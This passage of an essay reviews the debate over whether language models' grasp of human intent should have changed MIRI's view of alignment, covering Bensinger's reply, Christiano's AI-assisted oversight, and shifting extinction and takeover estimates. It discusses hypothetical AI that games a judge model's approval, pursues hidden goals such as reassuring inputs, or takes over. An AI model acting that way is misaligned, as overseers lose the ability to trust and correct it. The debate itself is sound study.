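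The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought Christiano was describing a world remarkably close to one he might have outlined in 2016, except for the timing. That fits the comparison fairly well. Christiano has come much closer to Yudkowsky on dates and somewhat closer on speed, but he still gives a different reason for the danger and a different condition for ending it. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation shortly before the lectures, but that isn't evidence either way about whether his views changed, and he spoke to Patel as a private citizen.

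### Whether language models should have changed MIRI's view

The development since 2021 that looked most like evidence against MIRI was that chatbots turned out to understand what people want. In Yudkowsky's older writing, an "outcome pump" grants wishes literally. If someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, the building may explode and throw her clear. MIRI's example of the cauldron that floods the floor illustrates a similar problem. By 2023, anyone could ask GPT-4 whether either result was what the person had in mind, and it would answer no.

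Critics concluded that a large part of the problem had become easier and that MIRI ought to say so. One critic cited a post by Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov as representative of the field's work before 2020. It describes a robot that learns what people care about by looking at the world, for instance by noticing that nobody has broken a vase. The critic later said it had been naive to assume that alignment researchers held firm views that implied predictions about the world before superintelligence, and that they would revise those views in response to evidence.

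Bensinger replied on MIRI's behalf that its argument had never depended on AI being bad at language. The outcome pump in the story did understand its user poorly, but a pump that was good at conversation would still need the right goals. Yudkowsky had long distinguished predicting what people would say from sharing their preferences, and had always expected a superintelligence to be excellent at prediction. MIRI's first technical research agenda, in 2014, took care to explain that poor language skills were not the problem. Bensinger argued that anyone who concludes alignment is easy because AI is good at language would have to show that MIRI once thought alignment was hard because AI was bad at language.

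The reply is convincing about what MIRI used to believe, because the agenda was written before the evidence arrived and is more reliable than anyone's memory of old conversations. The critics still have a point about difficulty. If nobody could write down a score for good outcomes, developers can use a model that judges outcomes about as well as a person does to provide one. Christiano's proposal for AI-assisted oversight depends on this. Using a model this way leaves open whether training against its score produces an AI that cares about the outcomes or only about the judge's approval, which was Yudkowsky's original worry.

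MIRI's Bensinger did concede one point, that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for instance before it could match people at science in general. He said this had changed some of their models of AI. The concession matters because Ngo had based his hopes on a period when AI would be only partly capable, and AI that talked like a person years before it could do science like one was a small part of that period.

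The same argument continued in 2026, when lc cited a conversation with Anthropic's Claude as a sign that the model cared about events in the world. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* replied that nobody knew whether the preference was about the world or about the model's own inputs. A system whose only goal was to receive reassuring inputs could give the same answers. Settling this would require a way to identify a model's goals without relying on what it says.

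Some researchers outside the 2021 debates have nevertheless become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job the month before because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. Both changed their minds before the Hugging Face hack. In the same year, Christiano, watching many of the same models, told an audience to expect even odds of a takeover if nobody slowed down.
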